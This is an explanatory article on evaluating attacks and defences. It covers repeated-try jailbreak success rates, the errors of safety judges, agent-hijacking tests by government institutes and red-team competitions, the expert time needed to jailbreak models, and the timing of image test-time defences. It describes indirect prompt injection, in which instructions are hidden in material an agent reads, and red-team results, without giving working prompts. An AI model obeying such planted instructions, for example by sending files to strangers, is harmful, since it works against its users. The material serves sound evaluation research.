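Many papers avoid randomness by using greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, object that deployed chatbots don't use greedy decoding. A model that refuses under greedy decoding may still sometimes comply in everyday use.

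### Predicting many tries from few

Running thousands of tries on every request takes a lot of computation, so evaluators would like to predict the result from fewer. Putting each request's success rate over, say, 100 tries into the formula above doesn't work for requests that rarely succeed. A request with a 0.2% chance of success per try will probably fail all 100 times, and the formula then predicts that it will never succeed. In fact, it has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries.

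Feng and colleagues instead assume that the chances p_i follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The share of requests that still resist then shrinks as a power of the number of tries:

$$1-\text{ASR@}N\approx(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The evaluator estimates α from the first n tries. With α = 0.4, about 40% of the requests still unbroken after n tries would remain unbroken after 10n. In twelve combinations of attack, model and judge, this method used 100 tries to predict the success rate within 1,000 tries, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method.

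Over five repeats, the predicted success rate for the specially trained attack on GPT-4.1-mini was 74.3 ± 1.4%, close to the measured 75.2%. The ±1.4 doesn't include uncertainty from the choice of requests, which adds a standard error of about 3.4 points because there are only 159 of them. The measured rate also depends on which judge decides whether an attack succeeded. For the random-change attack on Llama 3.1 8B, the success rate after 1,000 tries was 97.6% with one judge and 88.0% with another.

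### Small prompt sets and details of the set-up

Beyer and colleagues followed the evaluation from the prompt set to the verdict and put numbers on several sources of error.

| Source of error | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Few prompts | 75 successes on 150 prompts | 95% interval from 41.7% to 58.3% |
| Set-up details | one attack on Llama 3.1 8B, five reasonable set-ups | success between 71% and 85% |
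| Missing system prompt | same attack and model | 47% success |
| Mishandled whitespace character | one attack on Llama 2 7B | 63% success instead of 91% |
| Choice of judge | two common judges, 5.27 million responses | success rates up to 25 points apart |

The system prompt is the developer's standing instruction to the model. The set-up details include how the code formats the conversation and how precisely it stores the model's weights. Each set-up was tested on only 100 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about 4 points. Chance may therefore explain part of the range from 71% to 85%, but it can't explain the 28-point drop caused by the whitespace error. That error makes the model look safer without any visible fault.

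Common prompt sets contain only 100 to 500 requests, and some papers use as few as 40. With 20 successes on 40 prompts, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 34% to 66%. Papers also pick different subsets, often without listing them, which prevents the prompt-by-prompt comparison that would reduce this uncertainty.

Some prompts used to measure attack success aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed 160 prompts from a large study and found one asking for tips on adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they judged that complying with one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, complying with two clearly wouldn't, and the other seven were borderline. The large study had reported success rates above 80% in this category for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but answering a harmless question isn't a failure by the model.

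Attack budgets are often unequal too. One common attack takes 256,000 forward passes per request at its default settings, and another takes about 60,000. Papers tend to report each attack at the setting that gives the highest success rate, although the first attack can do well with far fewer steps. Beyer and colleagues want evaluators to fix either the budget or the success rate and compare the other. They also want every defence tested on harmless requests, since a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero.

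In their view, small prompt sets are still useful when an effect is large and help researchers with little computing power. That is reasonable for a new attack that breaks nearly every prompt, but not for a defence that improves on its predecessor by five points.

### How judge errors change the rate

A judge can miss harmful responses or flag harmless ones. Its true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it flags, and its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it flags. If a is the true success rate on one try, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is

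$$\text{measured rate}=\text{TPR}\cdot a+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-a)$$

Take a judge that flags 90% of harmful responses and 5% of harmless ones.

| True success rate | Measured success rate | Share of flagged responses that are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| 2% | 6.7% | 27% |
| 20% | 22.0% | 82% |
| 80% | 73.0% | 99% |

The judge's errors more than triple the 2% success rate, because almost all responses are harmless and the 5% of them wrongly counted as successes outnumber the real ones. The same errors slightly lower the 80% rate.

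Repeated tries increase the effect of a judge's false positives on the attack success rate. Suppose a model never produces anything harmful, and the judge wrongly flags 1% of its responses. If the evaluator counts a request as broken once the judge flags any of 100 responses, the expected attack success rate is 63%. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking the successes of many-try attacks by hand.

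An evaluator who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that dates from 1978 and, in the notation used here, reads

$$\hat a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates the two error rates from a small set of human-labelled responses, then adjusts the pass mark instead of the result. To show that a model's true failure rate is below 2%, a developer using the judge above would have to show that the measured rate is below 6.7%.

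The correction is unreliable when attacks rarely succeed. If humans label 100 responses as harmless and the judge flagged five of them, the 95% interval for the judge's false-positive rate runs from about 1.6% to 11%. A measured attack success rate of 6.7% could then mean a true rate anywhere from zero to nearly 6%.

Comparisons between models can be misleading when the judge makes different errors on each model. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models both have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge correctly classifies 80% of the responses from each, but the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This happens if the judge flags 90% of harmful and 30% of harmless responses from the first model, but 76% and 16% from the second.

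Beyer and colleagues found a case in a paper on OpenAI's o1 where human checks changed the conclusion. According to an automated judge, o1 resisted 87.5% of 313 harmful prompts and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted 78.9%, a significant difference (p ≈ 0.004). When humans checked the responses, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the difference was no longer significant (p ≈ 0.38). These tests don't account for both models facing the same prompts. A paired test does, but it would find o1's remaining lead of about six prompts significant only if the models' results differed on fewer than ten prompts.

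### An audit of judges under attack

Developers usually validate safety judges on ordinary responses, where the judges agree well with humans. Attacks can make a model produce garbled or evasive text unlike anything in those tests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 6,642 responses produced under attack.

The responses came from 100 HarmBench requests, five attacks and four open models of 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses first, and humans labelled only those it flagged as harmful. They scored these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. A check of 90 labelling assignments found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful.

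Humans considered only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22%. The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. The audit then tested four other judges on a subset of 2,746 responses, half harmful and half harmless, so guessing would score 50%. Average accuracy was between 53% and 57%, depending on which of the paper's figures one uses. For unaltered requests, the HarmBench judge scored 45% on responses from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% on responses from the larger Gemma model.

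Adjusting the judges' thresholds wouldn't have helped much. The area under the ROC curve measures how well a judge ranks harmful responses above harmless ones, regardless of threshold, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. For one judge on Llama 3.1 8B, the area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks.

Combining judges didn't solve the problem either, because they tend to make the same mistakes. On some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous and still wrong. When three of the four judges mislabelled a response, the remaining one was right as little as 17% of the time. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, also found that juries of several models helped but remained sensitive to style. Apologetic wording alone could shift a judge's preference between two responses by up to 98%.

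Judges are generally more accurate than "coin flip" suggests. StrongREJECT's screening removed the plain refusals, which are easy to judge and make up most responses. If a judge gets 900 obvious refusals right and 55 of 100 difficult responses, its overall accuracy is 95.5%. But the attack success rate counts the flagged responses, so poor accuracy on them can make that rate badly wrong even when overall accuracy is high. The audit can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the responses it didn't flag.

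Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of "harmful". The labellers counted partial compliance as harmful, whether or not the information was correct or usable. A judge that counts only useful criminal instructions as harmful would label some responses differently, even if it applied its own definition correctly.

The audit corrected the success rates by multiplying them by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that humans also considered harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction. That attack relies on drawing many responses, which gives the judge many chances to err. The correction is probably too severe for requests with several flagged responses. At 22% precision, at least one of five flagged responses would be harmful 71% of the time if the judge's errors were independent, though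 errors on the same request probably aren't. The audit's advice to collect several flagged responses per request is sound because having more of them makes it more likely that at least one is harmful.

It also proposes a benchmark restricted to the 41 kinds of request that judges handle best, on which their average accuracy is 70%. These kinds were selected using the same labels used to measure accuracy, so accuracy on new responses may be lower. Even 70% is poor on a balanced set, and the benchmark does not cover the harms that are hard to judge.

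### Simple targets or realistic harms

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, would avoid using a judge wherever possible. They argue that the usual tests confuse what a model ought to refuse with whether an attacker can make it depart from its intended behaviour. For example, a model may reproduce copyrighted text because its developer never forbade it, yet some benchmarks count this as a lack of robustness.

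They propose two kinds of simpler test. One uses a narrow harm that software can recognise, such as slurs. The other gives the attacker a precise target, for example a model trained to withhold a key unless it receives a hidden trigger. Success is then unambiguous, and because the evaluator knows that a successful input exists, a failed attack must have been too weak. Ordinary jailbreak tests can't establish this, because automated attacks on language models often fail even without restrictions on the input, whereas for images the failure of an unlimited attack is a sign of a faulty evaluation.

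Rando and colleagues make a similar case from the history of the field. Researchers still haven't solved image robustness after a decade, even though it had a clear goal, a numerical limit on the attacker and gradients to guide the search. Language models lack these advantages. Harm has no formal definition, automated searches do worse than human attackers, and companies change their models without notice, so others can't repeat the test. If evaluators couldn't reliably measure robustness for images, they will struggle even more with language models.

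Simplified tests can be criticized as unrealistic, since nobody deploys a chatbot to guard a planted key. Schwinn and colleagues concede that such tests may widen the gap between research and real threats. Real attackers face systems with filters and monitoring, and some of the most effective jailbreaks were simple rewordings that people found and automated searches had missed. Rando and colleagues consider the related view that the problems look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security.

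They answer that there are two good reasons to do this research, and that each paper should state which one it has. A convincing example is enough to warn of a real vulnerability, even if nobody can quantify the harm. Comparing methods requires a target that researchers can score. This seems right, and it means that a broad jailbreak benchmark with an unreliable judge serves neither purpose well. The planted key would measure how well an attack searches, but a high score wouldn't show that a deployed model is dangerous.

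Tests on AI agents can sometimes combine a realistic harm with a clear outcome. An agent is a model that acts through software, for example by reading and sending email. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The evaluator can check whether the agent carried out the attacker's task, such as sending a file to a stranger, without needing a judge to decide whether text was harmful.

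### Repeated tries in official and laboratory tests

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) repeatedly tried to hijack an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 and updated that December, reports that the average attack success rate across five tasks rose from 57% on one try to 80% within 25. If attacks on every task had a 57% chance of success on each try, practically all would have succeeded within 25, so the agent must have resisted some of them almost every time. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each task, which also distinguishes attacks that send a harmless email from attacks that steal files.

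A better attack raised the success rate more than repeated attempts did. In one test environment, the strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed attacks for this model, and the best one succeeded 81% of the time on held-out tasks.

Both institutes later worked with the security company Gray Swan on a public competition. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants made over 250,000 attempts to attack 13 leading models and succeeded at least once against every model. Gray Swan ranks the models by the share of all attempts that succeeded. This rate depends partly on who chose to attack which model and how long they kept trying, so it isn't comparable with a one-try rate on a fixed set of tasks.

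Anthropic has published attack success rates for several numbers of tries. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the rates from a Gray Swan benchmark as 4.7% on one try, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every scenario had the same 4.7% chance on independent tries, the rates would be 38% within ten and 99% within 100. The model evidently resists some attacks far more reliably than others, which readers can't tell from the one-try rate alone.

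The setting affects the success rate as much as the number of tries does. VentureBeat reports that when Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, operated a computer through its graphical interface without extra safeguards, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time on one try and 78.6% within 200 tries. With safeguards, the rate within 200 tries was 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, no attack succeeded in 200 tries.

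Not all companies report this much. VentureBeat later compared companies' documents and found that Anthropic's May 2026 document on Opus 4.8 included results for up to 200 tries, OpenAI's on GPT-5.5 included a single prompt-injection score, and Google's on Gemini 3 included none.

More recent attack success rates are much lower. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that success within 15 tries on a Gray Swan benchmark fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5, and that no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios are a random sample of their kind, zero successes in 129 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%. That range accounts only for the choice of scenarios, not for a new attack designed for Opus 5, like the ones that raised CAISI's figure from 11% to 81%.

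## What timing figures show: nine test-time defences compared

Papers on robustness often report times as well as accuracies and success rates. Inference time is how long a defended model takes to classify one input. Attack time is how long an automated attack runs, and expert time is how long skilled people need to get past a model's safeguards. A long time isn't necessarily a sign of security, because a slow defence can still be weak, and attack and expert times depend on the attacker as well as the model.

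### Inference time and robust accuracy

An adaptive test-time defence does extra work on every input before answering, usually by running an optimisation. Some adjust the image, as Defense-GAN does, and others adjust the network's internal values. In a 2022 study, Croce and colleagues re-tested nine of these defences on CIFAR-10, choosing the attack to suit each one. They compared each defence's accuracy and speed with those of the same network without it.

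| Defence | Extra work on each input | Inference time | Reported accuracy | Re-measured accuracy | Plain network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SODEF | passes features through a neural ODE block | 2× | 57.76% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| ATLD+ | takes one step towards images that look clean to a discriminator | 4× | 65.07% | 12.6% | 7.7% |
| Anti-adversary layer | takes two steps that raise confidence in the current label | 8× | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
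| AID-Purifier | takes ten steps away from images that look attacked to a detector | 40× | 52.65% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| HD | takes 20 steps that raise the loss summed over all classes | 46× | 65.70% | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| Closed-loop control | corrects the network's internal values | 59× | 50% | 5.6% | 0.0% |
| ADP | adds noise to ten copies, denoises them and averages the predictions | 176× | 69.71% | 33.7% | 0.0% |
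| Contrastive reversal | takes 40 steps guided by altered copies and other images | 407× | 63.83% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| SOAP | minimises a second training loss at eleven strengths | 518× | 51.02% | 3.7% | 0.0% |

The budget was 8/255 for every defence except closed-loop control, which Croce and colleagues tested at 2/255, the setting of its strongest published result. The original paper claimed 50% accuracy for this defence, but Croce and colleagues got 34.5% when they repeated its test, and their table lists the lower figure as the reported accuracy.

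All nine published accuracies were 4.7 to 52.5 points too high. The accuracy reported for SOAP, the slowest defence, came from a test with one-step perturbations computed on the undefended network. Croce and colleagues reduced SOAP's accuracy almost to zero with a 1,000-round attack that used gradients from its intermediate images as well as its final one. The anti-adversary layer could never have helped much, because raising the classifier's confidence in a label doesn't correct a wrong one. An attack that uses only the predicted label worked equally well with and without the layer, and perturbations computed on the undefended network lowered accuracy to 63.7% in both cases.

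A rank correlation can test whether slower defences are more robust. It runs from −1 (the slowest defence is the least robust, and so on down the list) to 1 (the two orders agree):

$$r = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of defences, and d_i is the difference between defence i's rank by inference time and its rank by accuracy. For the eight defences tested at 8/255, the squared differences sum to 104, which gives a correlation of −0.24. Ranking the defences by gain over the plain network instead of accuracy gives a sum of 68 and a correlation of 0.19.

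Eight defences are too few to settle whether slowness and robustness are related. The 95% intervals for the correlations run from roughly −0.8 to 0.6 for accuracy and from −0.6 to 0.8 for the gain, and a correlation would have to exceed about 0.74 in size to be significant. Leaving out SOAP alone changes the correlation with accuracy from −0.24 to 0.14. The comparison can't rule out a real relationship, but it gives no reason to treat slowness as evidence of robustness.

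The plain network's accuracy predicts the defended accuracy far better, with a rank correlation of 0.96. The five defences built on adversarially trained networks scored between 43.8% and 66.6%, and none scored higher than its network did without the defence. The other three scored between 3.7% and 33.7%. Much of the robustness that a reader might credit to these defences came from the underlying network.

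Croce and colleagues conclude that four of the defences make their networks weaker. The evidence is convincing for AID-Purifier, which lowered robust accuracy by 5.5 points. With SODEF and HD, the networks classified only 17 and 20 fewer images correctly out of 1,000, so it is safer to say that these defences added nothing. Only ADP clearly helped, raising a network with no robustness to 33.7% robust accuracy. However, it makes inference take 176 times as long, and ordinary adversarially trained networks are more robust without that delay.

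The benefit also varies with the dataset. AID-Purifier lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it from 10.5% to 25.0% on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, at a budget of 12/255. The plain SVHN network was unusually weak, and Croce and colleagues got more than 40% with standard adversarial training.

### How settings and code affect speed

Even the inference times are an imperfect guide to how much computation a defence needs. Closed-loop control needs nine passes through the network per prediction, five forward and four backward, but took 59 times as long as the plain network. HD needs 41 passes but took only 46 times as long. Croce and colleagues warn that the network design, the hardware and the quality of the code affect these ratios. With better code, closed-loop control might well be the faster of the two.

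*Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) presents speed as an advantage of its purifier. The purifier uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a short code and rebuilds it in one pass. Li and Ji timed it on 1,000 attacked Fashion-MNIST images against Defense-GAN, which takes L gradient steps from each of R starting points.

| Defence | Steps L | Starts R | Time for 1,000 images | Time per image and gradient step |
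|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense-VAE | none | none | 9.03 s | no gradient steps |
| Defense-GAN | 200 | 10 | 441.81 s | 0.22 ms |
| Defense-GAN | 400 | 10 | 875.48 s | 0.22 ms |
| Defense-GAN | 200 | 20 | 876.10 s | 0.22 ms |
| Defense-GAN | 400 | 20 | 1,720.13 s | 0.22 ms |

Defense-GAN's time grows in proportion to L × R, so users can make it almost as fast or slow as they like. Defense-VAE was 49 times faster than Defense-GAN at its usual setting, but this ratio may be partly due to how the code was written. A single pass through Defense-VAE took 9 milliseconds per image, about 40 times as long as one of Defense-GAN's gradient steps. That seems slow for such a small network, and the figure may include the time to load the model or to handle the images one by one. Li and Ji name the graphics cards (Nvidia Titan Xp) but don't report the batch size, the number of repeats or the spread of the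 timings.

These times are useful to anyone running the defence, but they don't measure resistance to attack. Under Jalal and colleagues' attack, Defense-GAN had 5% accuracy at 2,000 gradient steps per image and 3% at 400,000. At Li and Ji's rate, 2,000 steps take less than half a second and 400,000 take nearly a minute and a half.

### How long an automated attack runs

The RobustBench paper (Croce et al.) gives the running time of AutoAttack on four networks, each on one Nvidia V100 graphics card. The last column below divides that time by the number of images still classified correctly after the whole attack.

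| Dataset and budget | Network | Robust accuracy | Running time | Time per surviving image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | WideResNet-28-10 | 78.80% | 15.1 hours | 6.9 s |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-28-10 | 62.82% | 11.8 hours | 6.8 s |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ | WideResNet-34-10 | 28.84% | 6.6 hours | 8.2 s |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 25.31% | 1.6 hours | 4.6 s |

AutoAttack skips images it has already broken, so it finishes sooner on weaker models. The two CIFAR-10 networks have the same architecture and took almost the same time per surviving image. The first run took longer because more images survived, and robust accuracy already measures how many survive.

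Other differences in running time are unrelated to robustness. The CIFAR-100 and ImageNet networks have similar robust accuracies, but AutoAttack took four times as long on the CIFAR-100 network. That network is much larger, and its test set has 10,000 images instead of 5,000. A newer graphics card would shorten all four runs without making any of the networks less robust.

These hours also don't measure the time needed to break a model, because AutoAttack spends most of its time on images that it never breaks. It would run for a long time on a network with masked gradients too, since it would keep trying images whose adversarial examples it couldn't find.

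Attack time also depends on how efficient the attack's code is. Kassis and colleagues sped up attacks on diffusion purifiers by as much as 41 times without changing the purifiers. They purified random copies in parallel and stopped as soon as the attack succeeded. The largest savings presumably come from images on which the attack succeeds early, so readers can't apply the same factor to other published times.

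A slow defence can make its own evaluation less accurate. If a defence made every pass through the network 518 times slower, an 11.8-hour AutoAttack run would take about 255 days. Evaluators who can't wait that long use fewer attack steps, fewer random draws or fewer images. Using fewer steps or draws usually weakens the attack, which makes the defence look more robust than it is. Shortcuts can also affect the defence itself. The 2022 study of test-time defences processed 50 images at a time instead of the original 512 to fit contrastive reversal on one graphics card, and the smaller batches may have weakened the defence.

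### High attack cost as a form of security

Increasing the computation an attack requires is a respectable security strategy. Websites store passwords using deliberately slow functions, so that a thief who steals the list has to run one for every guess. Croce and colleagues argue that the extra computation in test-time defences could similarly become a strength if it forced even more computation on the attacker.

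In *Test-Time Adversarial Defense with Opposite Adversarial Path and High Attack Time Cost*, Yeh, Yu and Lu (2025) trained a purifier to push an image in the opposite direction to an attack, past the clean original and towards even lower loss. The version that takes the most compute combines this purifier with two diffusion processes, so an attacker who wants the full gradient has to compute it through both. They compared this two-path version with DiffPure on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and reported the attack time per image.

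| Attack | DiffPure, accuracy | DiffPure, attack time | Two paths, accuracy | Two paths, attack time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 80.92% | 593 s | 81.25% | 6,881 s |
| PGD with EOT | 46.88% | 3,633 s | 53.12% | 22,722 s |
| DiffAttack | 46.88% | not reported | 93.75% | 20,397 s |

An attacker using PGD with EOT needed about an hour per image against DiffPure and more than six hours against the two-path purifier. If that is the fastest way to attack the purifier, the time required would deter someone who needs thousands of adversarial images, but probably not someone who needs only one.

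The gain in accuracy is much less certain than the gain in time. The PGD percentages are consistent with a test on 64 images or fewer, and on 64 images the difference between 46.88% and 53.12% is four images. A long running time can also mislead. DiffAttack ran for 5.7 hours per image and hardly lowered the purifier's accuracy from 95.31% on clean images, whereas PGD reduced it to 53.12%. DiffAttack didn't suit this defence. Yeh and colleagues explain that it computes its gradient along only one of the two paths. They also acknowledge that they may have overestimated robustness because their gradients are approximate.

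The size of the slowdown varies within the paper too. In the table, BPDA with EOT took 11.6 times as long against the two-path purifier as against DiffPure. In a separate timing test with smaller batches, it took 3.0 times as long, with 7,517 seconds for the two-path purifier and 2,509 for DiffPure. According to the paper's analysis, a second path should double the time.

A claim of security through cost has to cover every possible attack. Let C* be the cost of the cheapest attack that succeeds with at least some chosen probability q. Then for any attack A that someone has run successfully,

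$$C^* = \min_{A':\ \text{success}(A')\,\ge\, q}\ \text{cost}(A') \;\le\; \text{cost}(A)$$

The defender needs a lower bound on C*, but timing a successful attack gives only an upper bound, and timing an unsuccessful one gives none. Measured robust accuracy has the same limitation. A lower bound would require a proof or, failing that, many people trying hard for a long time to find a faster attack without success, which is how cryptographers come to trust a cipher.

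Attackers often find a faster method, because they may be able to skip most of a slow defence, whereas a password thief has to run the slow function to check each guess. The most effective attack on SODEF bypassed its neural ODE block by reusing perturbations made for the plain network. HD takes 20 optimisation steps, but Croce and colleagues computed perturbations using only five. These reduced the full defence's accuracy to 61.1%, compared with 65.9% for perturbations made on the plain network.

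The defence delays every input, whether or not anyone has attacked it. In Yeh and colleagues' separate timing test, attacking a set of images took 103 times as long as purifying them. If fewer than about one in 103 incoming images has been attacked this way, the defender spends more computing time than the attackers do. A higher ratio of attack time to purification time would favour the defender, but only if it holds for the attack that takes the least computing time.

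### How long experts need

Several organisations report how long their own specialists took to find a jailbreak, an input that gets a language model to answer requests it should refuse. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, jailbreaking one model took 40 times as much expert effort as jailbreaking another released six months earlier. The comparison covers only certain kinds of malicious request. The institute found weaknesses in every system it tested.

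Computer Weekly reports that the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests, rose from minutes to several hours. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable report finds* (2025) links that increase to the 40-fold figure. A 40-fold increase would turn ten minutes into just under seven hours.

The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute's red team, which plays the attacker, needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. Against another model, the team used a custom algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts. The team's "expert time" therefore depends partly on tools that other attackers may not have.

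The same team's jailbreak times vary widely with the target. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says some kinds of request took only about ten minutes because companies have concentrated their safeguards on a subset of misuse. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A single "time to jailbreak" means little unless the evaluator also states which requests counted and how reliably the jailbreak had to work.

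If a team gets past a safeguard in six hours, others with the same skills, tools and access can do it in six hours or less. The six-hour figure doesn't measure how long a beginner would take, or how quickly a more inventive team could succeed. Once someone publishes a working jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes to copy it.

Chance also affects these times, because a team can discover a given weakness in a given model for the first time only once. If a team is equally likely to succeed at every moment, a single success after six hours is compatible, at the 95% level, with an average time anywhere from under two hours to more than 200. Under the same assumption, two equally hard models would produce times that differ by a factor of 40 or more in about one of every 20 comparisons. Real times probably vary less, since experts tend to try familiar techniques first, and AISI saw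 an increase across several generations of models. Still, a reader should know whether 40 is the ratio of two single attempts or of two averages.

When a team tests models released at different times, it has usually gained experience and better tools by the time it tests the newer one, so a rise in the hours needed may understate the improvement. The rise could instead overstate the improvement if the developer has fixed the particular weaknesses this team reported, because those fixes may make the model harder for this team to break than for others.

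FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) measures effort in dollars. It estimates what it would cost to reliably jailbreak each of four models, tested under identical conditions, into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, but FAR.AI did not break Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. Identical conditions make this a better comparison than hours collected from different teams. For the two models that didn't break, however, the test shows only that the attacks FAR.AI tried failed within the effort it spent, so the cost of breaking them is unknown.

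### How to measure and report times

The first run of a program is often slow because the computer is still loading the model, reserving memory or compiling code, so evaluators should do a few warm-up runs and leave them out of the results. They should also make sure the graphics card has finished its calculation before they stop the timer, because a program normally sends work to the card and continues without waiting for the result.

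They should then repeat the measurement and report the median with a measure of spread, such as the range of the middle half of the runs. Yeh and colleagues, for example, ran each measurement five times, and their two-path purifier took 72.84 ± 34.41 seconds. Four runs of about 57 seconds and one of about 134 would produce almost exactly those figures. The median would then be about 57 seconds, but the mean would not be close to any of the runs. DiffPure's time varied much less, at 35.20 ± 0.67 seconds.

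Yeh and colleagues do state that they ran that test on four images, with a batch size of two, on one V100 card. Readers need both the hardware and the batch size to interpret a timing figure. The batch size matters because a graphics card can often process many images in little more time than one. Dividing a batch's total time by the number of images gives the average time per image, but a user who submits a single image may wait much longer. A count of forward and backward passes is also useful because it doesn't depend on the hardware, though it misses delays caused by inefficient code.

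Attack times also need care because some attempts reach a time limit without succeeding. Statisticians call such a time censored, meaning we know only that the true value is larger than the limit. Suppose ten attempts each have a ten-hour limit. Six succeed, after 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 8 hours, and four don't.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| average of the six successes | 4.0 hours |
| average of all ten, counting each failure as ten hours | 6.4 hours |
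| total time divided by the number of successes | 10.7 hours |
| median of all ten | 7.0 hours |

The first two averages are too low. The first ignores the hardest cases, and the second assumes that every failed attempt was about to succeed. Dividing the total time of 64 hours by the six successes gives a sound estimate of the mean if the chance of success stays constant over time. The median doesn't depend on that assumption, because the four failed attempts would rank after the six successes however long they eventually took. If more than half the attempts fail, the evaluator can say only that the median exceeds the limit. When attempts have different time limits, the evaluator can use all the data by plotting a Kaplan–Meier curve, which estimates the share of targets still unbroken after each length of time.

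A test in which every attempt fails still gives a lower bound on the average time to success. If ten independent ten-hour attempts all fail and the chance of success per hour is constant, the average is at least 33 hours with 95% confidence (100 hours divided by 3.0). This bound applies only to the attack used in the test. If masked gradients caused the attack to fail for all 100 hours, the bound would still be 33 hours, even if a better attack could break the model in minutes.

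## Checklists and tests for the evaluation itself

A broken attack can produce the same accuracy figure as a robust model. Researchers first tried to tell these cases apart with checklists for authors, and since 2022 they have also had tests of the attack itself.

### What the checklists require

Carlini and colleagues included a checklist in their 2019 guidelines. It has three parts: severe flaws that can invalidate a claim, common pitfalls, and checks for special cases. Authors should state a threat model, attack the complete defence with an adaptive attack, report clean accuracy, list every attack setting, and release the code and the trained network. They should also confirm that their results fit together:

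- An attack with many steps succeeds more often than a one-step attack.
- A larger budget raises the success rate, and a very large one reduces accuracy to guessing.
- Attacks that use the model's gradients succeed more often than gradient-free attacks or perturbations made on another network.
- Doubling the number of steps doesn't raise the success rate any further.

If one of these tests fails, the attack is probably missing adversarial examples. Authors should also combine attacks image by image. If two attacks each succeed on half the images but never on the same ones, robust accuracy is 0%, not 50%.

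Carlini and colleagues warn that the checklist items are "neither necessary nor sufficient". A useless defence could satisfy all of them, but some of the strongest defences of the time, such as Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, did not.

Croce and colleagues extended this advice to models that run an optimisation on each input, in a study of nine test-time defences. Evaluators should reuse perturbations made for the plain network, try gradient-free attacks, and attack the whole defence with APGD. If the gradients fail, they should try several BPDA approximations, and if the defence is random, they should use EOT or fix the random seed. They should also design an attack for the particular defence and check that it is stronger than the general ones.

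An evaluator who reuses AutoAttack's perturbations on another defence may be testing mostly unaltered images, because by default AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it finds no adversarial example. SODEF scored 60.9% this way, 7 points more than the plain network, but the lead disappeared when Croce and colleagues kept the perturbations with the highest loss.

Conferences ask more general questions in their checklists. In 2021, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked authors whether they had reported error bars, for example over random seeds, and the total amount and type of computing used. In 2026, NeurIPS rejects papers without review if they leave out the checklist. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable, and reviewers see the answers. But "no" is generally not a reason for rejection, and in both 2022 and 2026 NeurIPS gave the same example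 of a good reason for answering "no", which is that error bars would take too much computation.

The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* covers the exact number of training and evaluation runs, the average result and its variation, the average running time or energy use, and the computing infrastructure.

CVPR, a computer-vision conference, introduced a mandatory compute form for 2026. Authors must describe their hardware, but reporting the compute used for the main result and the total used during development is optional. Reviewers don't see the form, and CVPR publishes only aggregated data, so the form doesn't help anyone reading a particular paper.

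A general question about error bars also leaves open the most important choice of which sources of variation to include. Authors can answer "yes" after rerunning an attack on one trained network, even though the resulting error bars leave out both sampling error and training-seed variance.

### Flawed evaluations after the guidelines

The 2019 guidelines didn't stop researchers from overestimating the robustness of their defences. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2022), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, point to 13 later defences where this happened. They don't say how many sound evaluations appeared in the same period, so the count doesn't give a failure rate. They think researchers mostly neglected the guidelines because applying them is difficult.

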